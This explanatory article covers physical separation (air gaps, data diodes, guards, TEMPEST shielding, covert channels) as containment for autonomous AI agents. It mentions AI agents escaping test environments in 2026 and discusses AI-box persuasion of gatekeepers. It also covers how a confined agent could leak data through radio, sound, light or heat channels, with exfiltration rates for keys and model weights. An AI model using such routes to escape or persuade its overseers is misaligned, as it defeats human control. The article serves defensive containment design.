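# Air gaps, separate hardware and physical keys as safeguards against autonomous AI systems

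## What physical separation means and what it is meant to prevent

Physical separation uses hardware, distance or human action to limit what software can reach or do, instead of relying only on other software to block it. The best-known form is the air gap, in which a computer or network has no wired or wireless connection to less trusted networks. Armed forces, nuclear plants and stock exchanges have used air-gapped systems. Other forms include machines reserved for one purpose, and keys or buttons that a person must operate before a system will act. Engineers designed most of these measures to stop human intruders and spies. In 2026, AI agents got out of their test environments, which raised the question of whether the same measures can contain software that makes its own plans.

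The term "air gap" comes from plumbing, where it means the open vertical space between the mouth of a tap and the rim of the sink below. Clean water falls through the gap, but dirty water has no path back up. Orange County, Florida, in its sheet *Air Gap (AG)*, requires a gap of at least twice the outlet's diameter and never less than an inch. The county rates a well-maintained gap as the best protection against backflow in theory, but warns that it is not always practical and that a bypass nullifies it. A hose running from the tap into the basin is such a bypass. Computer air gaps often fail the same way, through a connection added for convenience. The analogy is imperfect because water crosses the plumber's gap in one direction, while an air gap between computers stops automatic traffic both ways.

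### Networks, sandboxes and agents

A network is a set of computers that exchange data. A computer joins one through a network interface, which may be a cable socket and its circuitry or a radio such as Wi-Fi. Egress is data or connections leaving a protected system.

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) says that two systems are separated by an air gap when they have no physical connection and data passes between them only by hand, under human control. Its example is a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another. Data can therefore cross an air gap, but not automatically. The definition doesn't mention wireless connections, though an unplugged laptop with live Wi-Fi has no air gap in any useful sense. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly". The proposal came up on a mailing list of the CA/Browser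 Forum, where browser makers and the issuers of web certificates agree on security rules.

Commercial use of the term is looser. TechTarget's *air gapping* entry includes a "logical air gap", which separates systems on the same network through measures such as encryption and access rules. A better name is logical isolation, because software or configuration enforces the separation while the equipment stays physically connected. *Air-Gapped* (Nguyen, 2026), a sponsored paper from the SANS training institute, describes modern architectures as turning isolation into "a control objective rather than a fixed condition". That may suit an IT department with many systems to run, but it makes it harder to tell what would have to fail before something got through.

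Two kinds of logical isolation are common with AI. A sandbox is a restricted environment for running untrusted code or an agent's actions. According to the *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a program in a sandbox usually cannot reach the file system or the network. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others while software keeps them apart. One definition in NIST's *Virtual Machine (VM)* entry describes a system that "appears to be at the disposal of a particular user" while it draws on the resources of a real machine. A VM can therefore look like a separate computer to its user without being physically separate.

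An agent is an AI model that works on a task by taking many actions with tools, such as a browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus the software that gives it tools, and notes that organisations can run such systems with little or no human oversight.

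### A scale of separation

The six arrangements below are ordered from weakest to strongest by how well they contain a program. The question for each is what has to fail before the program can reach anything outside. Much of the detail on failures comes from *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016), which surveys ways to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, while keeping it contained.

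1. Software restrictions on a shared machine. The operating system holds a list of the files and connections a program may use and blocks the rest. One error in the list or one flaw in the operating system is enough for an escape. Babcock and colleagues judged such sandboxes valuable but "not yet airtight", since people were still finding flaws in them. A perfect list would not cover the hardware either. Researchers had already used a web-page script to trigger RowHammer, a glitch in which a program's computation corrupts the machine's memory.

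2. A virtual machine. Here the program has a whole simulated computer to itself, and the virtualisation software underneath has to fail. Such failures happen: the 2016 survey cites two from the previous year. It also singles out graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, because they shared memory with the host machine and lacked the protections of ordinary processors. None of this matters if the VM has its own open internet connection, in which case nothing needs to fail at all.

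3. A separate machine with a filtered link. The program no longer shares a processor or memory with anything worth reaching, so flaws in virtualisation stop helping it. What remains is the link. The filter may have a flaw, or its rules may allow too much, or a permitted machine at the far end may have a weakness that opens the way to others.

4. A one-way link, or data diode, whose hardware can carry data in one direction only. If it points inward, the program can receive but cannot reply, and no software flaw will reverse the hardware. Data gets out only if a person carries it, a stray signal escapes or somebody has added a second connection. If the link points outward, it does nothing to stop data leaving.

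5. No link. People and stray signals are the remaining routes. Babcock and colleagues expected developers to create unintended connections while working around technical problems, which is the plumber's hose again. They also noted that a program could in principle signal to an observer outside by varying its computation and so the machine's radio emissions.

6. No link, plus shielding that blocks those emissions. Now either the shielding has to fail or a person has to carry something out. The technology exists, but its users in 2016 were mainly military.

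Developers can combine these arrangements by putting a sandbox inside a VM on a machine with no link. A program then has to defeat the inner layers before it can probe the outer ones, and an alarm on an outer layer gives people time to switch the machine off. Such layering also covers things that an air gap doesn't, including two that Babcock and colleagues wanted from a container: protecting the logs from tampering and returning the hardware to a clean state after each test. If a program rewrites the firmware (the low-level code stored in a machine's components) of an isolated computer, the change is still there when the next test begins.

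### Four aims that are easy to confuse

People separate systems to keep attackers out, keep secrets in, keep software from reaching other systems, or stop software from acting without permission. A measure that works well for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

A power company might send readings from a plant's control network to its offices over a one-way link. Nobody can send a command back along that link, so it keeps attackers out. It does not stop secrets from leaking, because the offices receive whatever the control network transmits.

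A ministry might reverse the one-way link so that documents can enter its classified network but nothing can leave. This keeps secrets in, but an attacker can still get a destructive file into the network by planting it among the documents. Classified networks generally apply few checks to incoming data and many to outgoing data, while some industrial safety systems do the opposite.

If a laboratory gives an agent full control of an air-gapped computer, the agent cannot reach other systems, but it can still delete the only copy of a dataset on that computer without anyone's permission. Suppose instead that a bank lets an agent prepare payments, and a clerk must press a button on a hardware token to release each one. The button prevents the agent from moving money without permission, but not from pasting customers' account numbers into a web form.

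NIST lists both approvals for consequential actions and network access permissions as examples of human oversight. Approvals govern what an agent does, while network permissions govern what it can reach, so having one does not provide the other.

Agents also undermine the assumption behind many air gaps that the hostile party is outside. NIST includes among the risks particular to agents the behaviour of models that nobody has compromised, such as a model that satisfies the letter of its task in an unintended way, and keeping attackers out does not prevent this.

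### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists were thinking about untrustworthy programs inside a system long before AI agents existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants to be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and pointed out that it is worse than ordinary malfunction. A leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a管 malfunctioning program gives wrong answers that the customer can notice.

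Lampson sorted the escape routes into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the confined program can write and another program can later read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels exist to carry information to the owner, but the program can add information they should not carry. In Lampson's example, the amount billed for the service could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels are not intended to carry data at all. For instance, if the program alternates between heavy and light work, another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed and read them as a message.

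A covert channel may be slow and noisy, but suitable encoding will get a message through as long as the program has some effect on the system. A slow leak matters more when the secret is small. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in a little over four minutes, while a one-terabyte file holding an AI model's weights (the numbers learned in training) would take about 250,000 years.

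A program is guaranteed to be confined if it makes no calls on any other program. Lampson called this total isolation and rejected it as impractical, because a program on a shared machine depends on the operating system even to read a file or take its turn on the processor. He instead proposed trusting the operating system and applying a principle called masking. The customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down. The bill is one such channel, so the customer calculates the proper amount from published rates and pays that. Where enforcement is too burdensome, the customer can accept a limit on how fast data leaks.

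A separate machine with no connection to others comes close to the total isolation that Lampson thought impractical in 1973. No other programs share the machine, so none can observe the confined program's speed or read its files. Information can still leave through the legitimate channel, the program's output, because people will eventually want the results.

### Boxes for advanced AI

That surviving channel became the main difficulty when researchers began to plan how to confine AI. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

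The problem is hard to solve because Lampson's masking doesn't work on an oracle's answers. A customer can mask a bill by calculating the right amount independently, but a person who already knew the oracle's answer would have no reason to ask. The answer therefore has to pass through unmasked, and the air gap offers no further protection once a person acts on it.

The usual evidence that an AI could persuade people to release it is the AI-box experiment, a role-play that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, began in 2002. Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to let it out, even though they stood to lose money by doing so. Babcock and colleagues report that others repeated the result. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a handful of games between volunteers with no real AI confined, but it does show that conversation alone can defeat containment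 that is physically secure.

One remedy is to narrow the channel through which the AI communicates. An answer chosen from four options carries two bits, so ten such answers can convey only one of about a million messages. Babcock and colleagues accept that limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice questions would stop it from persuading people to release it, but they class the measure as "heavy" containment because it severely reduces the AI's usefulness. They would rather match the channel to the system's ability. Past some level, they would allow no two-way conversation with an untrusted AI, and past a higher level they would treat even its log files with great care. The philosopher David Chalmers was more pessimistic, remarking that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless" (quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI*, 2020). "Pointless" is plainly right for an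 oracle, which has to release information to answer questions, but it is too strong for a test, because developers who only want to know whether a model passes can learn that from a single bit.

*On Controllability of AI* also describes a proof by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that containment is incomputable. Suppose a procedure could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. If it were applied to a program that performs some arbitrary computation and does harm only once the computation finishes, its answer would reveal whether the computation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine that. The proof is sound, but it only rules out a container that must judge every possible program correctly in advance. A locked room does not depend on such judgements, and neither did Lampson's scheme, which confines good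 and bad programs alike. The difficulty returns if the confined AI outputs a program that somebody intends to run outside.

In practice the judgement falls to whoever reads the output. According to NIST's *logical perimeter* entry, people commonly call the point where an appropriate authority reliably reviews a system's output an "air gap". This kind of gap is only as good as the reviewer, and agents give the reviewer far more to check than an oracle would. An oracle has one output channel, while an agent has one for every tool that can change something and may use them for hours without a pause. When NIST launched a standards programme for agents in February 2026, it observed that their real-world usefulness depends on how well they can interact with external systems and internal data. A physical air gap removes those connections.

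## Isolated networks and the ways data still crosses them

Building an isolated network mostly requires buying a second set of equipment. Keeping it isolated for years is harder, because the people who work on it still need files, readings and software updates brought in from outside. In most of the publicly known break-ins to isolated networks, attackers got in through these transfers.

### Building the network

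Classified government networks follow the idea most literally. Each has its own computers, switches and cables, and an employee who needs both a secret and an ordinary network gets a separate computer for each. In US intelligence agencies around 2001, one desk could hold as many as six computers. Installers keep the cables of the two networks apart, partly because a signal can leak from one wire into its neighbour. Most agencies don't own private cables between cities, so they encrypt the traffic in dedicated hardware at each site and send it over ordinary telecom lines. By the strict definition, such a network has no air gap, because it is physically connected to outside lines and only encryption separates its traffic from everyone else's.

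Radios need more attention than cables because nobody can see the connection. A new laptop comes with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and turning them off in the settings leaves the hardware in place for malware or a colleague to turn back on. Careful builders remove the radio card or order machines without one. In *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise advise nuclear plant operators to remove every unneeded function from a plant's computers if they can, disable it if they can't, and guard against its use if neither is practical.

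That document covers plants that use a newer licensing route, open to more kinds of reactor. For the reactors now running, the main guidance is Regulatory Guide 5.71, whose current revision came out in February 2023 (Gavrilas, *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*). A draft that the NRC issued a year earlier describes an example plant with five nested security levels and puts safety and security systems in the innermost, Level 4. Data flows only outward from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. The staff prefer hardware that enforces this direction, with a transmitter on the secure side and a receiver on the other. They also suggest cutting digital paths between machines on the same level, for instance by sending a temperature reading as an analogue voltage, which may be wrong but cannot install a program.

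The industry appears to have followed this pattern. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the plants' trade association, says in *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* that every US nuclear plant has put its key control systems behind either an air gap or a hardware isolation device. For the most critical systems in new plants, the NRC wants physical and logical boundaries to coincide, so that the network doesn't extend beyond the locked room.

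Maintenance laptops are a difficult case because they connect only occasionally. A technician may reprogram a controller with a laptop that was on hotel Wi-Fi the night before. The NRC's rules cover these laptops even though they are not a permanent part of the plant, and operators can treat them as either critical equipment or portable media. The simplest remedy is to keep the laptop on site permanently.

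Suppliers cause a similar problem when they want remote access to fix faults without travelling. The NRC's 2026 guide does not forbid this, but operators have to specify the conditions and make sure the access gives an attacker no route in. For equipment whose compromise could have severe effects, NRC staff also recommend a direct contract with every supplier. The supplier removes unneeded functions before delivery, and the plant checks the result when the equipment arrives.

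### Checking that it is isolated

A network drawing shows what the builders intended, which may differ from what they installed, so an audit has to start from the equipment. In the NRC's draft, inspectors walk from a critical device along every cable to its far end, noting links missing from the drawings and drawn links they can't find. If a cable disappears into a wall, an electrical test can establish where it comes out. The inspectors also check the settings of any firewall or diode along the route, and look at what else the device depends on, such as power and cooling.

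The NRC's staff class air-gapped systems as indirectly connected, along with systems behind one-way devices and "sneaker nets", in which people carry disks between machines on foot. A standalone machine can still be infected by malware from a drive or a piece of diagnostic equipment, and somebody may attach a peripheral without realizing it contains a radio. The staff therefore advise operators to protect standalone machines as diligently as connected ones.

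Inspecting a network's cables can miss a cellular modem inside a cabinet. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that modems fitted by operators, vendors or contractors may not appear in documentation or routine scans. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed equipment, cites the warning in its *2026 State of the Internet* (2026). A plant that scans its own internet addresses will not find such a modem, because the modem's address belongs to the phone company. Few organisations have a complete view of their systems. In a SANS survey of nearly 700 security professionals, 13% said they could see every stage of an attack across both their office and control networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026).

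### How often the gap turns out to be connected

The best-known figures come from Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity centre and testified to Congress in May 2011 (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, 2011). He said that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, the department had never found a control network separate from the company's business network. The two networks had 11 direct connections on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

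McGurk was counting links between a plant's control network and its own offices, though people often quote his numbers as if they described links to the internet. He did not say how many of the links had a firewall. The assessments were also voluntary. Teams went where a company asked for help, sometimes after an intrusion, so well-isolated plants were less likely to be in the sample. Even so, selection alone can't easily explain why hundreds of assessments found no isolated control network.

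Worse, internet scans find control equipment that anyone in the world can reach. Censys counted about 134,000 such hosts in early 2026, up from about 129,000 in 2024. More than 40,000 were in the United States. About 70% were on consumer and mobile networks, often because a pump house or substation had no other way to get online. More than 80% also ran an ordinary service such as a web server or remote login, according to Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026), so an attacker may not need to know anything about industrial protocols.

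PT Security's *Bitsight* (2026) reports that another scanning company, Bitsight, found a higher number, averaging around 170,000 devices a month in 2025, and that an expected rise to 200,000 did not happen. The companies don't look for quite the same things, so the gap between their totals means little. Both found the number of devices roughly steady, and Bitsight researcher Umbelino (2026) writes in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* that risk grew even though the counts stayed flat.

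Nobody knows how many of the owners meant their equipment to be isolated, so neither total is a count of failed air gaps. CISA warned in July 2026 that attackers were reaching exposed controllers at water and wastewater plants, changing the passwords and cutting the controllers off from their operators. Censys reports that the attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, with incidents in at least seven states.

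### Is the air gap a myth?

A month after McGurk testified, the control engineer Eric Byres (2011), in *#1 ICS and SCADA Security Myth*, attacked the idea that air gaps protect industrial systems at all. (ICS stands for industrial control systems, and SCADA is the software that supervises equipment spread over a wide area.) *The Air Gap*, a magazine column Byres published in 2013, gave the fullest version of the argument. It describes what happens after an engineer disconnects the network cable. A consultant sends corrected control logic, Adobe issues a patch for the program that staff use to read their manuals, and the laboratory develops a better process recipe. The engineer has to bring all of these to the plant floor on a USB drive or a laptop. In Byres's view, the plant has only replaced its network link with pathways that are harder to manage and just as easy to infect. Byres allowed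 for exceptions in trivial devices, such as a home thermostat, and perhaps in nuclear reactors.

Vendors seemed to be coming round to the same view. Siemens recommended an air gap in its security notices in 2011 but dropped the advice a few months later. In *SCADA Air Gaps*, Byres also corrected readers who took the criticism of air gaps as an attack on separation technology in general. Byres considered both firewalls and data diodes valuable, and was disputing the belief that a control system can be truly isolated.

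A reply to the first post appeared within three weeks. Digital Bond's *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011) pointed out that true air gaps were still routine in classified installations, in the water sector and around safety systems. It also acknowledged their cost. In the mid-1990s factories began connecting their control systems to business software, which generally saved a large site 3–8% of its costs. Sites that disconnected now would keep running safely, but few would still make money. The reply proposed a one-way gateway that sends readings out and lets nothing back in. It rejected the argument that a plant which must let in the occasional patch may as well have a permanent connection through a firewall. It conceded that neither gaps nor gateways protect against insiders, or against whatever comes in with the patches.

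Both sides had a commercial interest. Byres's articles ran on the website of Tofino, a brand of industrial firewall, and the reply came from someone who had just joined Waterfall, which makes one-way gateways. They also disagreed less than the titles suggest, since both accepted that data has to get in and that drives and laptops carry malware. They disagreed about whether cutting the network link still achieves much once people are carrying files across by hand.

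The reply is more convincing here. An attacker with a network connection can make thousands of attempts, watch what happens and adjust, while one who depends on a USB drive has to wait for somebody to carry it in and may never find out whether it worked. Byres's point does apply to owners who trust the gap so much that they stop protecting the machines behind it.

Commercial pressure to connect has grown. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) covers a separate SANS survey, in which 37% of industrial organisations had deployed or were piloting AI to automate or optimise their processes. Of the AI systems in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to the control system, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents did not know whether another 26% could do so.

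### Removable media

Carrying a file by hand is the oldest way to move data onto an isolated network and needs the least equipment. To patch an isolated controller, for example, a plant employee downloads the patch on an internet-connected machine and checks the supplier's digital signature, which shows cryptographically who issued the file and whether it has been altered since. A dedicated scanning station then checks the file for known malware. The employee copies the file to a drive reserved for this purpose, carries it across, and checks the signature again in case the file changed on the way. A cautious plant tests the patch on a spare machine before installing it. The NRC's draft calls for the core of this routine when equipment behind a diode needs an update, which must contain no known malware and must arrive unaltered.

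These checks can miss malicious files. Scanners mostly recognise known malware, so a new program written for one target may pass. A valid signature proves that the file came from the supplier, but it doesn't protect against an intruder who has already broken into the supplier's systems. Help Net Security reports that 30% of respondents to the SANS survey named supply-chain compromise as a way in, up from 21% a year earlier.

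If the same drive travels back and forth, it can also carry data out, because software on the isolated side can write to it before it returns to a connected machine. Using write-once discs that go in and never come out avoids this, but it takes a lot of discs. It also doesn't stop people from deliberately taking data out. In 2010 the US Army analyst Chelsea Manning copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified systems and gave them to WikiLeaks. A congressman told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that studies the Defense Department commissioned afterwards found it had little ability to spot unusual behaviour on its classified networks.

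### Data diodes

A data diode sends data out of an isolated network without anyone having to carry a drive. In the version Digital Bond describes, a box on the plant's side contains a laser and a box on the office side contains a light sensor. The plant's box has no sensor, so even someone who takes over every computer in the office cannot send anything back.

Most network traffic uses a protocol called TCP, which requires data to flow both ways. The two computers first exchange messages to open a connection, and the receiver then acknowledges the data that arrives. If an acknowledgement doesn't come, the sender transmits the missing piece again. No reply can come back through a diode, so an ordinary TCP connection cannot open across it.

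The usual workaround is to copy a whole server. Many plants log their readings in a database called a historian. A computer on the plant's side queries the historian over a normal two-way connection and passes each new reading to the laser. On the office side, another computer receives the readings and enters them in a duplicate historian, which office staff can query freely. Each two-way exchange stays on one side, and only the data crosses.

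Since the sender never learns what arrived, it has to allow for losses in advance, and the simplest way is to send everything more than once. Take a file of one million packets (the small units into which networks divide data) on a link that loses one packet in 1,000:

- If the sender transmits the file once, about 1,000 packets go missing (1,000,000 × 0.001).
- If it transmits every packet twice and the losses are independent, a packet is missing only when both copies fail. That happens one time in a million (0.001 × 0.001), so on average about one packet goes missing.

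One missing packet hardly matters in a stream of temperature readings, but it can ruin a software update. Sending each packet twice gives the whole file only about a 37% chance of arriving intact. Sending each packet three times raises that chance to 99.9% but triples the original traffic.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that packets are lost independently, but in practice they tend to disappear in bunches, for example when the receiving computer falls behind and runs out of memory to hold them. If one in ten of the packets that lose their first copy also loses the second for the same reason, the file arrives with about 100 gaps instead of one. Engineers can reduce these losses by leaving time between the copies and keeping the sending rate below the receiver's limit.

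Error-correcting codes protect better against packet loss and add less traffic. With a suitable code, the sender adds five repair packets to every 100, and the receiver can rebuild the block from any 100 of the 105. At the same loss rate, and again assuming independent losses, the chance that any part of the million-packet file cannot be rebuilt falls to about 1 in 70,000, for 5% extra traffic. The sender still gets no confirmation that the file arrived. If the packets are numbered, the receiving computer can detect a gap, but somebody has to telephone the plant to ask for the file again.

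A diode cannot handle jobs that need two-way communication, such as when controllers report to a central computer and need a command back every few seconds. For those cases Digital Bond recommended a specialised firewall and named Tofino, the brand on whose website Byres was writing. The NRC's staff also warn that a diode alone does not satisfy their rules, because an attacker can bypass it through the supply chain, portable media, a wireless link or physical access to the plant.

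### Guards

A guard is a device between two networks that inspects each item and passes only what its rules allow. Unlike a plain diode, it examines content and can work in both directions. The US military began developing guards in the late 1970s to release information from classified systems, and one early model routed outgoing email through a human reviewer.

Suppose an officer on a secret network emails a report to someone on an unclassified one. The guard accepts the message as if it were the final recipient, so the two networks never share a connection. It extracts the content and checks the sender and recipient against approved lists. It checks the security label, confirms that the attachment is in a permitted format, and searches the text for forbidden phrases and the file for malware. If the message passes, the guard sends it over a new connection and logs what it did. If any check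 fails, the message stays on the secret side.

Firewalls do some of this too, but they mainly control which services and addresses may connect. Guards are also built differently from firewalls. Their designers keep the part that must work correctly as small as possible, and may put it on a separate computer, so that a fault elsewhere in the device cannot let data bypass the check.

A guard can only enforce what its rules describe, so a permitted message can still hold information that nobody approved. Lampson identified this problem in legitimate channels. How much a message can hold depends on its format. A weather report of ten two-digit numbers can hold at most 66 bits, while a one-megabyte photograph can hold about eight million, and a guard cannot reliably tell which of those bits carry unapproved information. Guards therefore work best on short, rigid messages and worst on the documents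 and pictures that people most want to send.

Commands to machinery are short and rigid, which makes them well suited to this kind of check. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey on AI in industrial systems, recommends placing such checks between an AI system and the controller it adjusts. According to Help Net Security, the checks would reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value can change and flag anything unusual, while a person would approve changes that affect safety.

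### Malware that made the crossing

In 2008 the US military found a worm called Agent.BTZ on its networks, including classified ones. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in 2010 that it came from an infected USB drive plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East. He wrote that the worm made it possible to send data to servers under foreign control, but he didn't say whether any was sent. The Pentagon banned USB drives for more than a year.

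The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, was built for sabotage. It reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on removable media, probably through contractors, even though those systems had no internet connection. It made centrifuges run at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that about 1,000 centrifuges failed. A Symantec executive told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that Stuxnet was the first publicly known threat to target industrial control systems.

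Using malware to steal documents from an isolated network takes two crossings, one to get the malware in and one to get the documents out. Stuxnet needed only the first because its instructions were built in, so a data diode that let data in but not out would not have stopped it.

In 2021, the security company ESET reviewed 15 years of malware built to attack air-gapped systems and found 17 "frameworks". *Jumping the air gap*, by ESET researchers Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz (2022), defines a framework as malware that sets up a covert, offline means of communication between an air-gapped system and the attacker. SecurityWeek reports that all 17 used USB drives and targeted Windows. Four of them first appeared in 2020. ESET's research blog, WeLiveSecurity (2021), attributes all the known frameworks to advanced persistent threat groups, the industry's term for skilled, patient teams that often work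 for governments. It adds that no publicly disclosed attack had used any of the more exotic methods from the research literature, such as leaking data by sound or radio.

A review like this can include only malware that someone has detected, and malware for isolated networks is hard to detect. One spying tool, ProjectSauron, went unnoticed for five years before researchers found it in 2016. All of the frameworks targeted Windows, which may also partly reflect where security companies have their software installed. Still, all 17 frameworks relied on USB ports, which is a strong pattern. Disabling those ports on an isolated computer would have blocked that method, so it is an obvious place for defenders to start.

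Later reports fit the same pattern. In 2024 ESET described a group it calls GoldenJackal, which stole data from isolated government systems in Europe on at least three occasions. The group also used USB drives, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*. The most recent figures are for industry. Help Net Security reports that 24% of respondents to the 2026 SANS survey named compromised removable media as an entry point, up from 15% the year before. That category includes engineers' laptops and vendors' media as well as USB drives. Many of the plants were also segmented rather than fully air-gapped, so the rise does not mean that air gaps are failing more often. It does suggest that hand-carried files are now a concern for industry as well as for the targets of foreign spies.

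### Updates need a way in

Commenting on the 2021 review, Alexis Dorais-Joncas of ESET warned that an air gap does not stop attackers from preying on "outdated systems or poor employee habits". It is hard to fix one of these without making the other worse. An isolated computer cannot download its own updates, so unless somebody brings them in, it accumulates flaws long since patched elsewhere, and any malware that gets inside can spread quickly. But each time somebody brings in an update, a careless employee or an infected drive could let malware in.

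Suppose, as an invented figure, that one in 10,000 trips with a USB drive brings in something harmful. A site that makes ten trips a month will make 1,200 in ten years, which gives it about an 11% chance of at least one infection. If it saves up the updates and makes one trip a month, the chance drops to about 1%, but known flaws can go unpatched for up to a month. Making fewer trips reduces only the risk from the drive, and doesn't help if an intruder has got into a supplier and the updates themselves are harmful.

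It makes sense for an isolated site to install some updates sooner than others. A flaw that an attacker can use only over the internet matters much less on a machine with no connection, so its patch can often wait. A flaw in the way a computer reads a USB drive or opens a document is urgent, because drives and documents do reach the machine. Updates to security software are also urgent, since ESET notes that up-to-date products can block several kinds of exploit these frameworks use.

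Larger sites often set up an update server inside the isolated network. An administrator brings in each update once, and the other machines install it from there automatically. This means fewer trips and gives the site one place to inspect incoming updates, but one bad update then reaches every machine. To avoid the remaining trips, sites may be tempted to let the server fetch packages from the internet whenever a machine requests one. The network is then no longer isolated. A package service at OpenAI was involved in the agent escapes of 2026.

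## Signals that escape without a cable

A computer gives off energy whenever it runs. Changing currents make its wires emit weak radio waves, its fans and disk drives make noise, its indicator lights flicker, and its processor warms the air. These emissions vary with what the computer is doing, so someone with a suitable receiver may learn about its data without connecting to it. Programs that share a processor can also leak information to each other through the changes in speed that Lampson described.

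Unlike Lampson's covert channels, some of these leaks have no deliberate sender. *Covert Channel Communication as an Emerging Security Threat in 2.5D/3D Integrated Systems* calls them side channels, because the information escapes as a side effect of how the equipment works. Governments encountered accidental leaks before deliberate ones, in machines built to keep secrets.

### TEMPEST

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted teleprinter messages with a Bell Telephone device called the 131-B2. A researcher testing one in a Bell laboratory noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab showed a spike each time the machine advanced a step. The spikes revealed the message being encrypted. According to *TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency, the Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit this in the field and told Bell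 to prove it. Bell's engineers set up in a New York building across the street from a Signal Corps code centre, about 80 feet away. They recorded signals for an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

Bell suggested three remedies: shielding, which encloses the machine in metal; filtering, which removes stray signals from power and signal lines; and masking, which hides the signal among others. Bell then built a shielded and filtered version of the device. The new machine did not shed heat well, and the enclosure made it hard to maintain and got in the way of the controls. The Signal Corps rejected it and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around their code centres.

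After the war people more or less forgot the problem. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951, when it read plain text from the same model a quarter of a mile down the signal line. New rules required code centres to control the ground for 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teleprinters at once so that the signals masked each other, or get a waiver. The 200-foot figure was arbitrary. NSA explains that it was the largest zone most stations could reasonably maintain, and interception from that far away would have been very difficult with the instruments of the time.

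TEMPEST became the NSA's cover name for the problem of equipment leaking signals. Every cipher machine the agency examined radiated, and its engineers found new leaks faster than they could fix the old ones. The machines also leaked information through sound, at least to an eavesdropper with a microphone in the room. Ordinary acoustic tiles made this worse because they removed echoes and left a cleaner recording.

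Some evidence suggests that other governments were listening. In 1962 a US officer in Japan found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital across the street from an American code centre. It was gone by the next day. In 1964 the Americans found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy, and a metal grid buried in the ceiling above the communications area. Neither find proves that anyone recovered a message, but Peter Wright, a former MI5 scientist, later described a success from 1960. British intelligence could not break the French diplomatic cipher, but Wright and a colleague noticed a faint second signal in the enciphered traffic that carried the unencrypted text.

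Shielding and distance are still the main defences. NATO has three grades of equipment, for places where an eavesdropper might get within about 1, 20 or 100 metres. A declassified NSA specification requires shielded enclosures to weaken signals by at least 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of the power. Installers also keep equipment that handles unencrypted secrets away from equipment that doesn't, a practice called "red/black separation". People can easily undo these protections. Staff at some US posts sometimes left the doors of their shielded rooms open.

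### Signals sent on purpose

A program can also vary a computer's emissions deliberately. The NSA had a separate code word, TEAPOT, for intentionally provoked emissions. Academic researchers took up the subject in the 1990s, and *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) reviews about 30 laboratory demonstrations, many of them Guri's own. They use radio, sound, light, heat, magnetic fields and even vibrations in a desk.

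Nearly all of these channels require cooperating software already running on the isolated computer and a receiver close by, such as a phone, a second computer or a camera with a view of the machine. An outside attacker therefore has to get malware across the air gap before using them.

The first precondition changes if the untrusted software is the AI agent itself, because nobody has to break in to put it at the sending end. The agent still needs something nearby that can receive and interpret its signal, which could be a second agent on a neighbouring computer or malware on an employee's phone.

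### How much can get out

The table gives rates and distances from published tests, and how long each medium would take to carry a 256-bit encryption key or a one-terabyte file of model weights.

| Medium | Data rate | Distance | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1–8 bits an hour | 40 cm | 1.3–11 days | more than 100 million years |
| Ultrasound | 20 bits a second | about 20 m | 13 seconds | about 12,700 years |
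| Radio | 480 bits a second | 7 m | half a second | about 530 years |
| Light | up to 4,000 bits a second | line of sight | less than a tenth of a second | about 63 years |
| Shared processor | about 360,000 bits a second | same machine | less than a thousandth of a second | about 8 months |

The heat and light figures come from *LED-it-GO* (2017), whose own experiment used a hard drive's indicator light. The 2013 ultrasound test used ordinary speakers and microphones, and the 2014 radio test used a mobile phone as the receiver. The shared-processor figure is for two virtual machines in Amazon's cloud, as The Register's *Researchers steal data from shared cache of two cloud VMs* (2017) describes.

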